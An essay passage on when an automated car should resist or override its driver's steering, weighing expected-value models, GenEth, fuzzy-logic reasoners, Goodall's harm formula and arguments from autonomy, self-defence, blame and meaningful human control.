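Suppose, using invented figures, that the computer detects 98 per cent of lane changes and recognises 95 per cent of dangers. Hard protection then prevents 93 per cent of the accidents. If 70 per cent of drivers give up when the wheel stiffens, soft protection prevents 65 per cent. If half of drivers heed a warning, warnings prevent 47 per cent.

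Hard protection is therefore always best at preventing accidents, even with an imperfect computer. But when the driver's action is safe, the computer interferes wrongly with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S), whichever response it uses. A needless warning is annoying, and a driver can push through a stiff wheel, but hard protection prevents the manoeuvre entirely.

### Putting a price on each error

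Inagaki and Sheridan describe these consequences without giving them numbers. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) offer a way to do so in an earlier paper, *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. To choose between a human and a machine by expected value, they multiply the severity of each possible error by its probability and compare the totals.

Let p be the share of such manoeuvres that really are unsafe, H the harm done when an unsafe one goes ahead, and C the harm done by blocking a safe one. Once the computer has detected the driver's action, hard protection is better than doing nothing if

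p × P("U"|U) × H > (1 − p) × P("U"|S) × C

The left side is the harm that refusal prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes. Suppose that 1 per cent of the manoeuvres are unsafe, and that the computer detects 95 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly classifies 2 per cent of the safe ones as unsafe. Refusal then prevents more harm than it causes only if H is more than about 2.1 times C.

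An ordinary lane change easily passes this test, because blocking a safe one delays the driver by a few seconds, while allowing an unsafe one may kill somebody. An emergency swerve may fail it. If the driver is steering round an obstacle that the car has not detected, blocking the swerve also causes a crash, so H and C may be about equal. With the same error rates, blocking such swerves would reduce expected harm only if more than about 2.1 per cent of them were unsafe. A maker therefore cannot justify blocking emergency swerves just by showing that its system is good at blocking unsafe lane changes.

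By the same arithmetic, soft protection can be the best choice only if drivers who are right push through the stiff wheel more often than drivers who are wrong. If both groups give up equally often, say 70 per cent of the time, a stiff wheel delivers 70 per cent of hard protection's net benefit, so either hard protection or no protection does better. Suppose instead that H is three times C, and that 70 per cent of mistaken drivers give up but only 20 per cent of correct ones do. With the error rates above, soft protection then has about 1.8 times the net benefit of hard protection.

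Drivers probably do differ in this way when they have time to check the mirror again. In a two-second emergency, a frightened driver who is wrong may pull as hard as one who is right, and most of the advantage disappears.

### Weak points in the probabilities

False alarms are difficult to reduce. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that engineers tend to accept more of them to miss fewer dangers, and that no single threshold suits drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk. The computer can wait to collect more information, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. Automatic action can start later than a warning, but it too must begin while there is still room to avoid a crash.

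The computer also makes more mistakes when it has to guess the driver's intentions. In one version of the lane-change case, it infers a planned lane change from more frequent glances at the side mirror. Detecting a foot on the brake or a firm pull on the wheel is much easier, so in the motorway case almost all the uncertainty is about the road.

The formulas multiply the probabilities because Inagaki and Sheridan assume that errors about the traffic and errors about the driver are independent. That is reasonable if separate sensors monitor the traffic and the driver. But low sun could dazzle the road-facing and driver-facing cameras at the same moment, and the product would then be wrong.

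The share p may change once drivers know what the car will do. According to Inagaki, Japanese regulators feared that drivers would stop paying attention if a system performed every safety action for them, which is why emergency braking was limited to reducing crash damage. He doubted that drivers would rely on such a device in this way, because they seldom see it work and can do nothing useful with the few seconds it saves. At Level 3, the driver may already have stopped watching the road, so p is probably higher from the start than among attentive drivers, which strengthens the case for refusal.

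Some designers reject the expected-value calculation altogether. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) holds that automation must follow people's directions and that users must keep ultimate control in any situation. Its example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to retake control. This principle rules out hard protection regardless of error rates. The expected-value condition would also have counted against the 737 Max system, because it acted on false sensor readings and a wrong intervention risked the loss of the aircraft.

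Inagaki and Sheridan favour a mixed arrangement in which the machine can take authority and the human can take it back. In Inagaki's simulator experiments with other colleagues, drivers who readily accepted automatic braking did not fully accept a car that blocked their steering, even though the computer never made a mistake.

### Duties learned from ethicists

Under an expected-value rule, the driver's wish to steer matters only insofar as steering prevents harm. Anderson and Anderson (2014) treat that wish as a separate consideration in *GenEth*, a program that derives a general principle from cases on which ethicists agree.

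One of their examples is whether a car should take control when its driver is speeding, straying out of lane or about to hit something. They list five duties: prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit, and prevent imminent harm to people. Each possible action gets a whole-number score on each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

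In one case, a driver who is alone in the car starts to brake for a bale of hay while a vehicle follows too closely to stop. Taking control from the driver scores −1 on collisions, −1 on autonomy and +2 on harm to persons. Leaving the driver in control scores −2, +1 and −2. GenEth uses only the differences, calculated by subtracting the worse action's scores from the better one's, which here are +1, −2 and +4. The table gives these differences for all six cases.

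| Case | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of lane, with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
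| 4. Driver brakes for hay, with a vehicle close behind | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver has not begun to brake for a person ahead and cannot change lanes | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

The program learns by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It begins with a rule that accepts every action as preferable to every other. It reverses each case to create a wrong answer, then raises the minimum differences in the rule until the rule rejects every wrong answer. If the rule then also rejects a right answer, the program adds an alternative clause that accepts it.

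After case 1, the rule requires only that the better action be at most 1 point worse for autonomy. In case 2 the better action is 2 points worse, so the program adds a second clause that also accepts an action if it is at least 1 point better on staying in lane. Case 3 introduces the duties on speed and harm but fits the existing rule, while case 4 requires a third clause.

After all six cases, one action is preferable to another if it meets any of these conditions:

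- it is better by at least 1 on staying in lane
- it is better by at least 1 on preventing collisions
- it is better by at least 1 on preventing imminent harm
- it is better by at least 1 on the speed limit, and worse by no more than 1 on imminent harm
- it is worse by no more than 1 on each of staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and imminent harm

Autonomy appears only in the last condition. In effect, the driver keeps control when taking it away would not substantially help fulfil the other duties.

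### Where the learned rule breaks down

The rule fits its six cases, but it contradicts itself when a driver swerves to save somebody. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a child, and the car could force the wheel back. Forcing it back scores +1 on staying in lane and −1 on collisions, autonomy and preventing harm, while letting the driver steer scores the opposite on each. Forcing the wheel back is then preferable under the first condition, because it scores 2 higher on staying in lane, but letting the driver steer is preferable under the third, because it scores 2 higher on preventing harm.

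The fault lies in the examples. In case 1, the only one with an evasive lane change, both actions have the same score for staying in lane, so the program had no example of a conflict between staying in lane and saving a life. Adding the child as a seventh case would force it to tighten the first condition. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything and expect more cases to refine the rule, but nobody can tell in advance which missing case will matter on the road.

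To test GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 questions from four fields, including medication reminders and search and rescue. They gave the same answer as the program in 123 of 140 cases, or 88 per cent, and a majority gave the program's answer on every question. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched. The other four matched in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. Only eight questions concerned driving, and six of those were the program's training cases. The test is therefore better evidence that ethicists agree about simple cases than that the driving rule works in new ones.

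The duty to prevent harm also covers "persons" in general. If braking would injure the driver and swerving would injure the woman on the hard shoulder, both injuries go into the same score, so the rule does not distinguish between them. Similarly, in Case 3, leaving the driver in control scores well on preventing harm because the passenger needs a hospital, but the danger that speeding poses to people outside the car is not scored separately.

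Anderson and Anderson leave time and probability out of the rule and expect other parts of the system to supply them. They also say that machines should not make decisions that ethicists disagree about. That would rule out letting the car decide the version of the motorway case in which only a swerve can save the driver, but someone would still have to decide what the car does there.

### Degrees of risk

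Whole-number scores are clumsy for things that change gradually, such as speed. Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over*, uses fuzzy logic, so a speed can be partly "high risk" and partly "low risk". Speed is not a high risk at all up to 40 mph and is entirely a high risk from 80 mph. In between, the value rises in a straight line:

high-risk value = (speed − 40) / 40

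The high-risk value is 10/40, or 0.25, at 50 mph and 32/40, or 0.8, at 72 mph. The low-risk value is 1 minus the high-risk value, so it is 0.75 at 50 mph and 0.2 at 72 mph.

Two other sensors rate the distance to the vehicle in front and the car's position in its lane, on scales where 10 is the most dangerous. All three readings go to two reasoners. The "right/wrong" reasoner represents duty, and the "good/bad" reasoner represents consequences, including the effect on the driver's autonomy. Each has two rules. Taking control is right (or good) if all three readings are high risk, and wrong (or bad) if all three are low risk.

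The strength of a rule is the lowest value among its conditions. Suppose the car is travelling at 72 mph, with a distance reading of 5.5 and a lane reading of 8. The high-risk values are 0.8 for speed, 0.5 for distance and 1 for lane, so the rule for taking control applies with strength 0.5. The low-risk values are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, so the opposite rule applies with strength 0.2. A lane reading of 8 counts as both entirely high risk and entirely low risk, a quirk of the curves Narayanan chose.

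Each reasoner converts these strengths into a number from 1 to 10, and a third component combines the two numbers. The car should take control if the result is 6 or more, and should not if it is below 5. Results in between are inconclusive.

Narayanan ran a simulation in which the three readings rose and fell at different rates. Of 308 samples, 227 (73.7 per cent) favoured leaving the driver in control, 20 (6.5 per cent) were grey and 61 (19.8 per cent) favoured taking control from the driver. These percentages are not shares of driving time, because the readings came from a signal generator and the simulation took more samples when the results were changing quickly.

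### What the two reasoners measure

Narayanan describes the parameters as chosen "for demonstration purposes" and leaves the real values to designers. Different curves would not fix the main problem: both reasoners use the same three sensors. Narayanan describes their parameters as different, but the published input settings are the same apart from one apparent misprint, and the rules have the same conditions. Whenever taking control is "right" to some degree, it is therefore "good" to the same degree before the conversion into numbers. The design cannot represent a case where the car has a duty to act but doing so would badly infringe the driver's autonomy, although such conflicts were the reason for having two reasoners.

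No sensor measures autonomy, so a driver who is deliberately overtaking and one who has fallen asleep get the same result if their speed, distance and lane position match. The sensors also do not measure harm to other people, except that a short distance suggests a crash. They do not distinguish a lorry from a motorcycle, and none of them detects a person on the hard shoulder.

Because all three readings must be high before the car takes control, the design also fails on easy cases. Suppose a driver in the middle of the lane is about to hit a person at 50 mph. Distance is a high risk but lane position is not, so neither rule applies, although the ethicists behind GenEth wanted the car to take control in such a case. The result is presumably 5.5, the midpoint of the scale, which both reasoners also gave in the grey samples. If so, "grey" often means that no rule applies, not that the arguments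 are evenly balanced.

A separate program then learned simple rules that sorted all 308 samples correctly. Under one rule, the car takes control at 66 to 85 mph when the distance reading is at least 5 and the lane reading is at least 8.04. Narayanan suggests that a system that generates its own training data in this way is less likely to pick up human prejudice. But the perfect score only shows that the learned rules match the fuzzy reasoner's decisions, and a human chose that reasoner's curves and principles.

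Narayanan would use the same rules to hand control back once the readings are low again. These rules don't account for whether the driver has had enough warning, which an expert stressed in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025).

A second version of the reasoner does account for harm to others. It compares the risk of killing a child ahead with the risk of killing an adult on the pavement. Its inputs include the age of the person ahead but not the risk to the car's occupants. One of its principles is that taking avoiding action is good if the person ahead is young. Narayanan calls the principles uncontroversial, but many people would object to a car that treats pedestrians differently according to their age.

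### A worked example

A rule for the motorway case has to put the driver's risk and the pedestrian's risk on one scale and keep them apart until somebody has chosen how to weigh them. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, offers a simple formula for a car that must choose between paths. For each path X, the car lists the possible outcomes x, multiplies the severity s of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

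f(X) = Σ s(x) × P(x | X)

The car then takes the path with the lowest total. Goodall calls this a primitive form of the calculation. The hardest technical task is identifying the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and the hardest moral task is deciding how severe each outcome is.

The following figures are invented probabilities of serious injury. The driver is steering towards the hard shoulder, and the car can either keep braking in its lane or allow the swerve. The pedestrian faces a small risk even if the car brakes, because it might hit the crate and knock it into her.

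| Path | Driver | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Keep braking in lane | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Let the driver swerve | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Let w be the weight on the pedestrian's injury compared with the driver's. Braking costs 0.10 + 0.05w, and swerving costs 0.02 + 0.40w. Swerving is better only if

0.02 + 0.40w < 0.10 + 0.05w

which means 0.35w < 0.08, or w below about 0.23. A car that allowed this swerve would be treating the driver's injury as more than four times as important as the pedestrian's. At equal weights, braking costs 0.15 and swerving 0.42, so the car should refuse. What w should be is a moral question that the formula leaves open.

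The sensors may report a pedestrian who isn't there. Let e be the probability that nobody is there, given that the sensors have reported someone. The pedestrian's risks count only if she exists, so both are multiplied by 1 − e. At equal weights, refusal is the better choice as long as 0.35 × (1 − e) is greater than 0.08, which holds until e passes about 77 per cent, and a different weight would change that limit.

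| Weight on the pedestrian (w) | Refusal pays until the chance of error passes |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 89% |

The limit is high because one mistake adds much more risk than the other. Blocking a harmless swerve adds 0.08 to the driver's risk (C), while allowing a swerve towards a real pedestrian adds 0.27 to the total risk (H). H is therefore about 3.4 times C, above the 2.1 that the invented error rates for Inagaki and Sheridan's model required.

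The car may also have mistaken a concrete block for a crate, in which case braking would give the driver a 0.60 chance of serious injury. If the pedestrian is certainly there, refusing the driver control is the better choice at equal weights unless the chance of a block exceeds 54 per cent. If there is only an even chance that she is there, the limit falls to 19 per cent. The car should therefore consider both doubts together, because two moderate doubts can reverse a decision that neither would reverse alone. A deliberate pull on the wheel should raise the car's estimate of the chance of a block, because the driver may have seen a hazard that the car missed.

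Real cars have more than two options. Goodall notes that at motorway speeds, braking and swerving together often works better than braking alone, and a small swerve within the lane might lower both people's risks. Such an option would remove much of the conflict, so the rule should have the car check for one before trading one person's safety against another's.

Adding up harm can also produce results that seem unfair. In Goodall's example, a car that minimises injury would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, which punishes the rider who took precautions. Goodall would start with broad rules that most people accept, such as choosing injury over death and protecting vulnerable road users first. When the rules conflict or give no answer, the car should brake and take evasive action.

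### Inputs that no present car can supply reliably

A car is good at measuring its speed, lane position and the force on the steering wheel. It can usually measure the distance to an object it has detected and often predict where that object will be a second or two later, as Waymo's system did with the motorcycle in Mountain View. The rules also need other kinds of input.

| Input | Where it is needed | What a car can supply |
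|---|---|---|
| Chance that a reported person is not there | Inagaki and Sheridan; the worked example | A confidence score, which may not match the true error rate |
| Chance that the car has missed or misjudged an obstacle | The worked example | Very little, since an undetected object leaves no reading |
| Chance of injury to each person | Goodall; the worked example | A rough estimate from the likely impact speed |
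| What the driver has noticed and intends | Setting p; choosing soft or hard protection | Gaze, posture and steering force |
| Respect for the driver's autonomy | GenEth; Narayanan | Nothing; designers assign a value |

Perception software often gives each object a confidence score, but a score of 0.9 does not guarantee that nine in ten such objects are real. Makers can check the scores against plenty of data from ordinary traffic, but they have far fewer examples of cases such as a person beside a van in low sun while the driver is pulling the wheel.

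Injury depends on facts the car lacks. Goodall cites crash statistics in which a driver aged 70 was three times as likely to die as one aged 20 in the same collision. A car could try to estimate people's ages with a camera, but many people would find that disturbing, and the car would still have no information about their health or how they will fall.

The driver's attention is just as hard to judge. The European Transport Safety Council's *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes in Level 2* points out that having "eyes on the road" does not mean having "mind on the road".

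Rough estimates are good enough when the stakes are very unequal. In the worked example at equal weights, refusal is the better choice whether the chance of a false detection is 5 or 50 per cent. Precision matters near the limits, but the car's estimates are not accurate enough to justify calculating to two decimal places. A maker could instead work through many such cases in advance and store a simple condition, for example that the car resists a swerve only when two different types of sensor have tracked a person in its path. Testers could then stage that situation on a track and count how often the car gets it wrong.

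## The case for leaving the last word with the driver

Before a decision rule can weigh the driver's risk against the pedestrian's, someone must choose how much each should count. At present the car's maker chooses, long before the emergency and without knowing who will be in it. The arguments for giving this choice to the driver appeal to the driver's autonomy, the right to self-defense, fairness in assigning blame, and what the driver may know that the car does not.

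### Whose life it is

*Technology as Moral Proxy* (Millar, 2015) argues that tools are not morally neutral, contrary to the common view. A device that settles a moral question acts as a proxy for whoever set it up. Under existing rules in medicine, proxies should follow the patient's wishes rather than their own.

A shorter version of the argument in Quartz, a news site, uses the case of an automated car approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road. A child runs out and trips in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill the person inside. The argument runs as follows:

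1. A competent adult should make the decisions on which their own life depends, as a cancer patient decides whether to have chemotherapy.
2. In some emergencies, the driver's life depends on which way the car goes.
3. The driver should therefore decide which way it goes.

Millar adds that the tunnel case has no correct answer, so any answer designers built into every car would be arbitrary. Even a design that matched the driver's wishes would be paternalistic, because the driver had no part in it.

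But a patient who refuses chemotherapy does not usually endanger anyone else, while a driver who chooses to go straight on kills a child. If people have a right to decide when their own lives are at stake, the child has that right too. Even in medicine, a patient who will die without a new kidney cannot consent on behalf of the donor.

Millar can reply that the right was never unlimited. Doctors respect a patient's autonomy "within reason", and the Quartz article proposes the same limit for cars. The analogy also fits well when a driver would rather hit the wall than the child, because patients may decline to be saved. Regulation 157 would still let a Level 3 car resist the turn into the wall. The driver's autonomy is a strong reason for the car not to resist, at least if the driver is alone, since a driver can't consent to the crash on behalf of passengers.

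Timing is a further difficulty, because a patient normally gets an explanation and some time to think, while a driver who has just looked up from a film gets neither. Millar proposes that makers explain the moral consequences and let users choose a setting beforehand. This supports an advance choice much better than it supports a steering wheel that always responds, and the two can conflict. Someone who calmly chose a setting that spares pedestrians may panic and steer towards one, and it isn't obvious that respecting the driver's autonomy then means following the steering rather than the setting.

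### Saving oneself

In the version of the motorway case with a concrete block, only a swerve towards the woman will save the driver. A defender of the swerve could argue:

1. A person may do whatever is necessary to save their own life, even if it kills someone else.
2. Only the swerve will save the driver.
3. The driver may therefore swerve, and the car should not prevent it.

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, accepts something like the first premise when the other person is the threat. She holds that if a man is chasing you across a meadow in a truck, you may blow up the truck with him in it, even if he is blameless because a villain injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. The same reasoning would let a driver ram a car that was forcing them toward a barrier.

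Thomson does not extend this permission to harming bystanders. She holds that you may not turn a runaway trolley away from yourself and onto someone who cannot get off the track, or run for safety across a bridge that holds only one person if this will topple the man already on it. The swerve resembles the bridge case because the driver gains nothing from the woman being there, but the only way out is through the place where she is standing.

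On Thomson's account, someone who turns the trolley in terror acts wrongly but may have an excuse. The difference between an excuse and a permission matters for the car's design, because an excuse reduces blame afterwards but doesn't oblige anyone to stand aside. A car that holds the wheel against a frightened driver may be preventing something that a court would forgive but that the driver had no right to do.

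The law makes similar distinctions. *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* discusses a proposal by the philosopher Santoni de Sio to program driverless cars according to the legal doctrine of necessity, which covers people who cause one harm to avoid another. He hopes that people who disagree about moral principles can still agree on an answer that courts have worked out in real cases.

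Necessity readily covers damage to property, so a driver may save a life by swerving through a fence, but it does not readily cover killing. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder after they killed and ate a companion. In 2000, the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins although the operation would certainly kill the weaker one. But the weaker twin's dependence was killing her sister, the weaker twin would have died within months anyway, and judges had examined the evidence beforehand. The woman on the hard shoulder, by contrast, is not the source of the driver's danger and would survive if the driver did nothing, and nobody has time to ask a court.

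The paper on legal necessity argues that Santoni de Sio's answer does not produce the intended agreement. Court decisions in this case support the same conclusion as Thomson's examples, though they can't settle a moral question by themselves.

Defenders of the driver can also appeal to a view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021). Some philosophers hold that each of us may give our own life extra weight, and that this can justify harming a person who has done nothing to lose their rights. But this would also seem to permit eating a baby to avoid starving, or trampling people who are blocking an escape. The philosophers who defend the view add further principles to exclude such cases. A driver who runs over a stranger on the way to safety looks very much like the trampler, so those principles may exclude the driver's case too.

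Adding up the risks gives a different answer. The invented probabilities of serious injury used to compare braking with swerving can illustrate this, with a block in place of the crate.

| Path | Driver | Pedestrian | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep braking in lane | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Let the driver swerve | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

A rule that minimised total harm would allow the swerve, even if it gave the driver no extra weight. A view based on rights would probably forbid it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, infringing a bystander's rights can be justified only if it prevents a substantially greater harm. Here the driver's risk falls by 0.58 and the woman's rises by 0.35, a ratio of about 1.7, whereas killing one person is normally justified only if it saves several. But Thomson's cases involve certain death, and she leaves open what people may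 do when the harm is only probable, as it nearly always is on a road.

Philosophers also disagree about whether drivers and pedestrians have an equal claim to protection. In one standard case, a careful driver with a well-maintained car loses control through no fault of her own and is about to kill a pedestrian. Jeff McMahan argues that the pedestrian may kill her in self-defence, because she knowingly chose a risky activity and it is fairer that she bear the harm when it goes wrong. Seth Lazar objects that the pedestrian could also foresee the risk of walking by a road. Jonathan Quong thinks that careful driving benefits everyone enough to be a justified practice, so the driver keeps her rights. If McMahan is right, a driver has even less claim to pass the danger on to someone on foot.

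The argument from self-defence is stronger when the driver merely gets out of the way. Suppose the driver can swerve onto an empty hard shoulder, but a motorcyclist following closely will then hit the block. The motorcyclist was already riding towards it, so the driver who swerves stops acting as a shield but does not redirect the danger. Hardly anyone would say that drivers must die to shield the traffic behind them. A car programmed to minimise injuries might still prevent this swerve, and its driver would then have good reason to object.

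### Blame without a chance to act

Some people who care little about autonomy still want the driver to have the last word, because the driver may have to answer for the crash. Their reasoning is:

1. It is wrong to blame someone for a crash that they could not have prevented.
2. A duty to watch the road and intervene exposes the driver to blame.
3. A driver can prevent a crash only if the car obeys the controls.
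4. A car whose driver has this duty must therefore obey the driver.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, examine whether a duty to intervene can be fair. They assume that automated cars will reach the market only once they are safer than the average driver. If the cars cut accidents by 15 per cent and the duty cut deaths by another 15 per cent, they think drivers would seem to have a moral obligation to look out for failures. But under this duty, blind people and many elderly or disabled people could not use the cars.

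They doubt that the duty would work for long. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. If automated cars average one per 2 million, a person who travels 15,000 kilometres a year will wait about 133 years, on average, for the accident they are supposed to watch for. Few people can concentrate under those conditions, and a driver who has looked away needs longer to take over than most emergencies allow.

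If drivers typically cannot react in time, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin regard blaming them as a form of defamation. A court that convicts a driver publicly declares that this person killed someone through inattention, which is false if the driver never had a real chance to intervene.

This undermines the argument for an override, because there are two ways to match blame to control. One is to give the driver control, but a driver with only two seconds to use the steering wheel has no real chance to avoid a crash. The other is to stop blaming the driver, which Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin prefer. Users would share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on distance driven. They reason that all users impose a similar risk on others and the one whose car crashes has simply been unlucky, so they also reject holding that user personally responsible. They see a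 duty to intervene as an interim arrangement for the early years of the technology.

The argument still holds where failures develop slowly. A driver who feels the suspension breaking up has time to act, so the law may reasonably expect the driver to take over, and the car must then allow it. No legal system should require a driver to intervene, approve a car that blocks the intervention, and then blame the driver for the result. If the car blocks the driver's steering, responsibility for the next few seconds belongs with the people who designed and approved that feature. This demand for consistency is hard to reject, though it gives the driver less than a general right to the last word.

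### What the driver knows

An appeal to the driver's knowledge avoids most of these disputes about rights:

1. Control should go to whoever knows the facts that determine the right action.
2. The driver sometimes knows such facts when the car does not.
3. The driver should therefore be able to overrule the car.

The second premise is plainly true. A passenger may have stopped breathing, or a man with an iron bar may be walking towards a car stuck in traffic. The car's sensors detect the man as a pedestrian, even though the driver can see that he is an attacker. Thomson's principles would let the driver move towards the attacker if there were no other escape, but a system that protects pedestrians would protect him too.

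However, drivers can be just as confident when they are wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin point out that people may override a system that was never going to crash, and that as systems improve, interventions could cause more accidents than they prevent. The Waymo test driver in Mountain View also had a reason to take over, but hit a motorcyclist. An expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* warned that passengers may create a risk by intervening when they feel unsafe or uncomfortable.

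How much control the driver needs in these cases depends on what the driver knows and how soon it matters. A medical emergency changes where the car should go and how urgently, but the driver knows no more than before about who is in the next lane, so a spoken instruction to go to the nearest hospital would serve better than a pull on the wheel. An attacker who knew that a car always stopped for pedestrians could trap its occupants by standing in front of it. The driver would need to move at once, but because the car is stationary, a maker could let the driver creep forward after a deliberate second press of the accelerator.

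The last case is an obstacle that the driver has seen and the car has missed. The driver knows something about the next two seconds that the car does not, and only the controls are fast enough to convey it. The argument that the driver may know more than the car is strongest here, but it does not cover a swerve towards a person whom the car has detected. In all these cases, part of the problem is that the car can detect which way the driver steers but not why.

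### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed a theory of control based on reasons, partly in response to concern about weapons that select their own targets. They set two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it.

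Neither condition requires a hand on the wheel, although the phrase suggests one. *CARE-Drive* (2026), which proposes a way to test whether AI driving models respond to human reasons, notes that tracking applies even when no human is directly involved in operational control. A person can also hold the wheel without having meaningful control, for instance if they don't understand what the system will do when they turn it.

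In 2020, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the theory to cars that either the human or the system can steer, such as a Tesla with Autopilot. Traffic psychologists distinguish three levels of control: planning the trip, choosing manoeuvres such as overtaking, and operating the steering and brakes. Someone who only enters a destination has control at the first level. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this is too little to guarantee safety or clear responsibility, so they also ask whose reasons the car responds to. They rank reasons by how close they are to the action, from a driver's intention to change lanes now to society's more distant commitment to protecting pedestrians.

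| Whose reason | In the motorway case | How it reaches the car |
|---|---|---|
| The driver, at this moment | Avoid the crate | The steering wheel |
| The driver, for the whole trip | Get home alive | The destination and settings |
| The woman on the hard shoulder | Not be hit | Sensors, and rules that the maker has programmed |
| Lawmakers | Keep road users safe | The conditions for approving the car |

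The driver's pull on the wheel is the closest reason. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's model, as the 2025 study of everyday driving summarises it, the car follows the closest reasons unless more distant values override them. Under this theory, a car that resists the swerve could therefore be acceptable, because it would be responding to the woman's reason and the lawmakers'. If the driver has spotted a block that the car missed and the hard shoulder is empty, all four reasons favour letting the driver steer.

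Not every wish counts as a reason. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system must track normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count in favour of an action. A drunk driver's desire to race would not qualify. The paper also argues that supporters of the theory must accept that some reasons depend on whose they are. That gives some recognition to people's special concern for their own lives, but the woman has the same concern for hers. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a review of the field, acknowledges that tracking is not value-neutral and that people disagree about whether particular systems achieve it.

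Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and six from industry, about which reasons matter in automated vehicles' decisions. Their paper, *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, is another version of the everyday-driving study. The researchers sorted the reasons into 13 categories and noted whose reasons they mainly were. The car's occupants appear in six categories, including comfort, trip efficiency and warnings before a takeover. Occupants do not appear under risk reduction, where the researchers listed other road users, designers and the general public. This partly reflects how the researchers sorted the answers, since occupants care about crashing too.

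The specialists then considered a car that is taking its passenger to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. Five expected the driver to take control and overtake, mostly to save time or escape the frustration of driving slowly. Several thought the car itself should cross the lines, for the sake of traffic flow, the cyclist's comfort or lower emissions. Only one, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist.

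Personal motives such as punctuality often shaped what the specialists expected to happen, while shared interests influenced what they thought should happen. They treated safety as non-negotiable but thought other considerations could outweigh traffic law. Even in this mild case involving a cyclist, they did not automatically give the driver's reasons the most weight. However, the views of eighteen specialists on this case cannot settle what a car should do in a crash.

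The tracing condition gives the driver a firmer claim. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* notes that governments, regulators, makers and the driver may share control and responsibility. Tracing fails if the maker understands the system's limits but the driver, who doesn't, carries the responsibility. A Level 3 car that can suppress the driver's steering comes close to failing the condition if it is sold to someone who believes the wheel always works. The driver is entitled to know before setting off when the wheel may not respond, regardless of who should have the last word.

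## The case for withholding control to protect others

A maker that has to tell buyers when the wheel may not respond must first decide which cases belong on the list. People who want the car to refuse its driver for the sake of others rely on one of three criteria:

- *Danger-shifting*: the override would shift danger onto people who did not create it.
- *Overall harm*: drivers' overrides do more harm than good overall, even if some of them help.
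- *Greater number*: the driver would have to accept a greater risk so that more people live.

Small variations on the motorway case show how the three differ. If the driver swerves away from the crate towards the woman, the override shifts danger onto her, and would do so even if drivers' overrides were usually wise. If the hard shoulder is empty and the driver swerves into a barrier, nobody else is in danger, but the swerve is still an override that made things worse. If a family is standing in the lane and the car can avoid hitting them only by swerving into the barrier, a driver who steers back into the lane is refusing to accept a greater personal risk that would let more people live.

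### Shifting danger onto people who did not create it

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission to write rules for automated driving. The former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio chaired it, and its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car executives and a Catholic bishop. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 rules. Under rule 9, people who help create traffic risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

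A natural justification for withholding control from the driver is McMahan's view that people who choose a risky activity should bear the harm when it goes wrong. This reasoning doesn't depend on how well the driver steers or how many people are at risk on each side.

The rule's protection depends on who counts as uninvolved, which the rule leaves undefined. A pedestrian on a pavement clearly qualifies. The motorcyclist in the Mountain View crash probably does not, because riding a motorcycle also puts others at some risk. The woman is somewhere in between, since she drove to the spot, but her van is now stationary and has nothing to do with the crate. If "involved" means taking part in motor traffic, the rule may not protect her. If it means having created this danger, the rule protects her, but then the driver is uninvolved too, because the crate fell off somebody else's lorry. The remaining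 difference is that the danger has already reached the driver but not her. The criterion therefore works best as a rule against moving danger from one person to another, whoever created it.

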